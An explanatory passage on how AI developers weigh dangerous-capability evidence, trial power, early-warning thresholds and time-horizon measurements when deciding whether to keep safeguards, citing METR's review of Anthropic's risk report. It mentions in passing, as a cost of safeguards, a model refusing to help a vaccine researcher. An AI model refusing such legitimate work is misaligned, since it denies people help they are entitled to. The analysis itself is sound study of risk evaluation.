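As an invented example, suppose a developer starts with a 5% probability, *p*, that its model is dangerous. The model then outscores virologists. If a dangerous model is twice as likely to do this as a safe one, *p* rises to about 9.5%. Next, a laboratory trial finds no significant difference. If such a trial detects real danger 25% of the time and gives a false alarm 2.5% of the time, *p* falls only to about 7.5%, and the developer should keep the safeguards. If the trial were large enough to detect real danger 90% of the time, the same result would lower *p* to about 1%, and the developer could drop them. This is why the size of the trial matters more for this decision than its headline result.

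This reasoning can be abused, because a large enough *L* would justify restricting any model, even one that knows no virology. *C* also has to include the harm done by safeguards, such as when a model refuses to help a vaccine researcher. Developers should therefore state the values they assume for *p*, *L* and *C*, and say what result would lead them to relax a restriction. Outsiders should check these estimates, because developers have a commercial interest in underestimating *p*.

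One solution for AI that automates research is to set an early-warning threshold well below the level considered dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

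Time horizons could serve the same purpose, but not with the tasks METR was using in early 2026, which could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Suppose a developer wanted stronger safeguards in place before its models reached a one-month horizon of 167 hours. It would have to act when the measured horizon reached about 36 hours, to allow for a measurement that is too low by a factor of 2.3 and for one more doubling before the next test.
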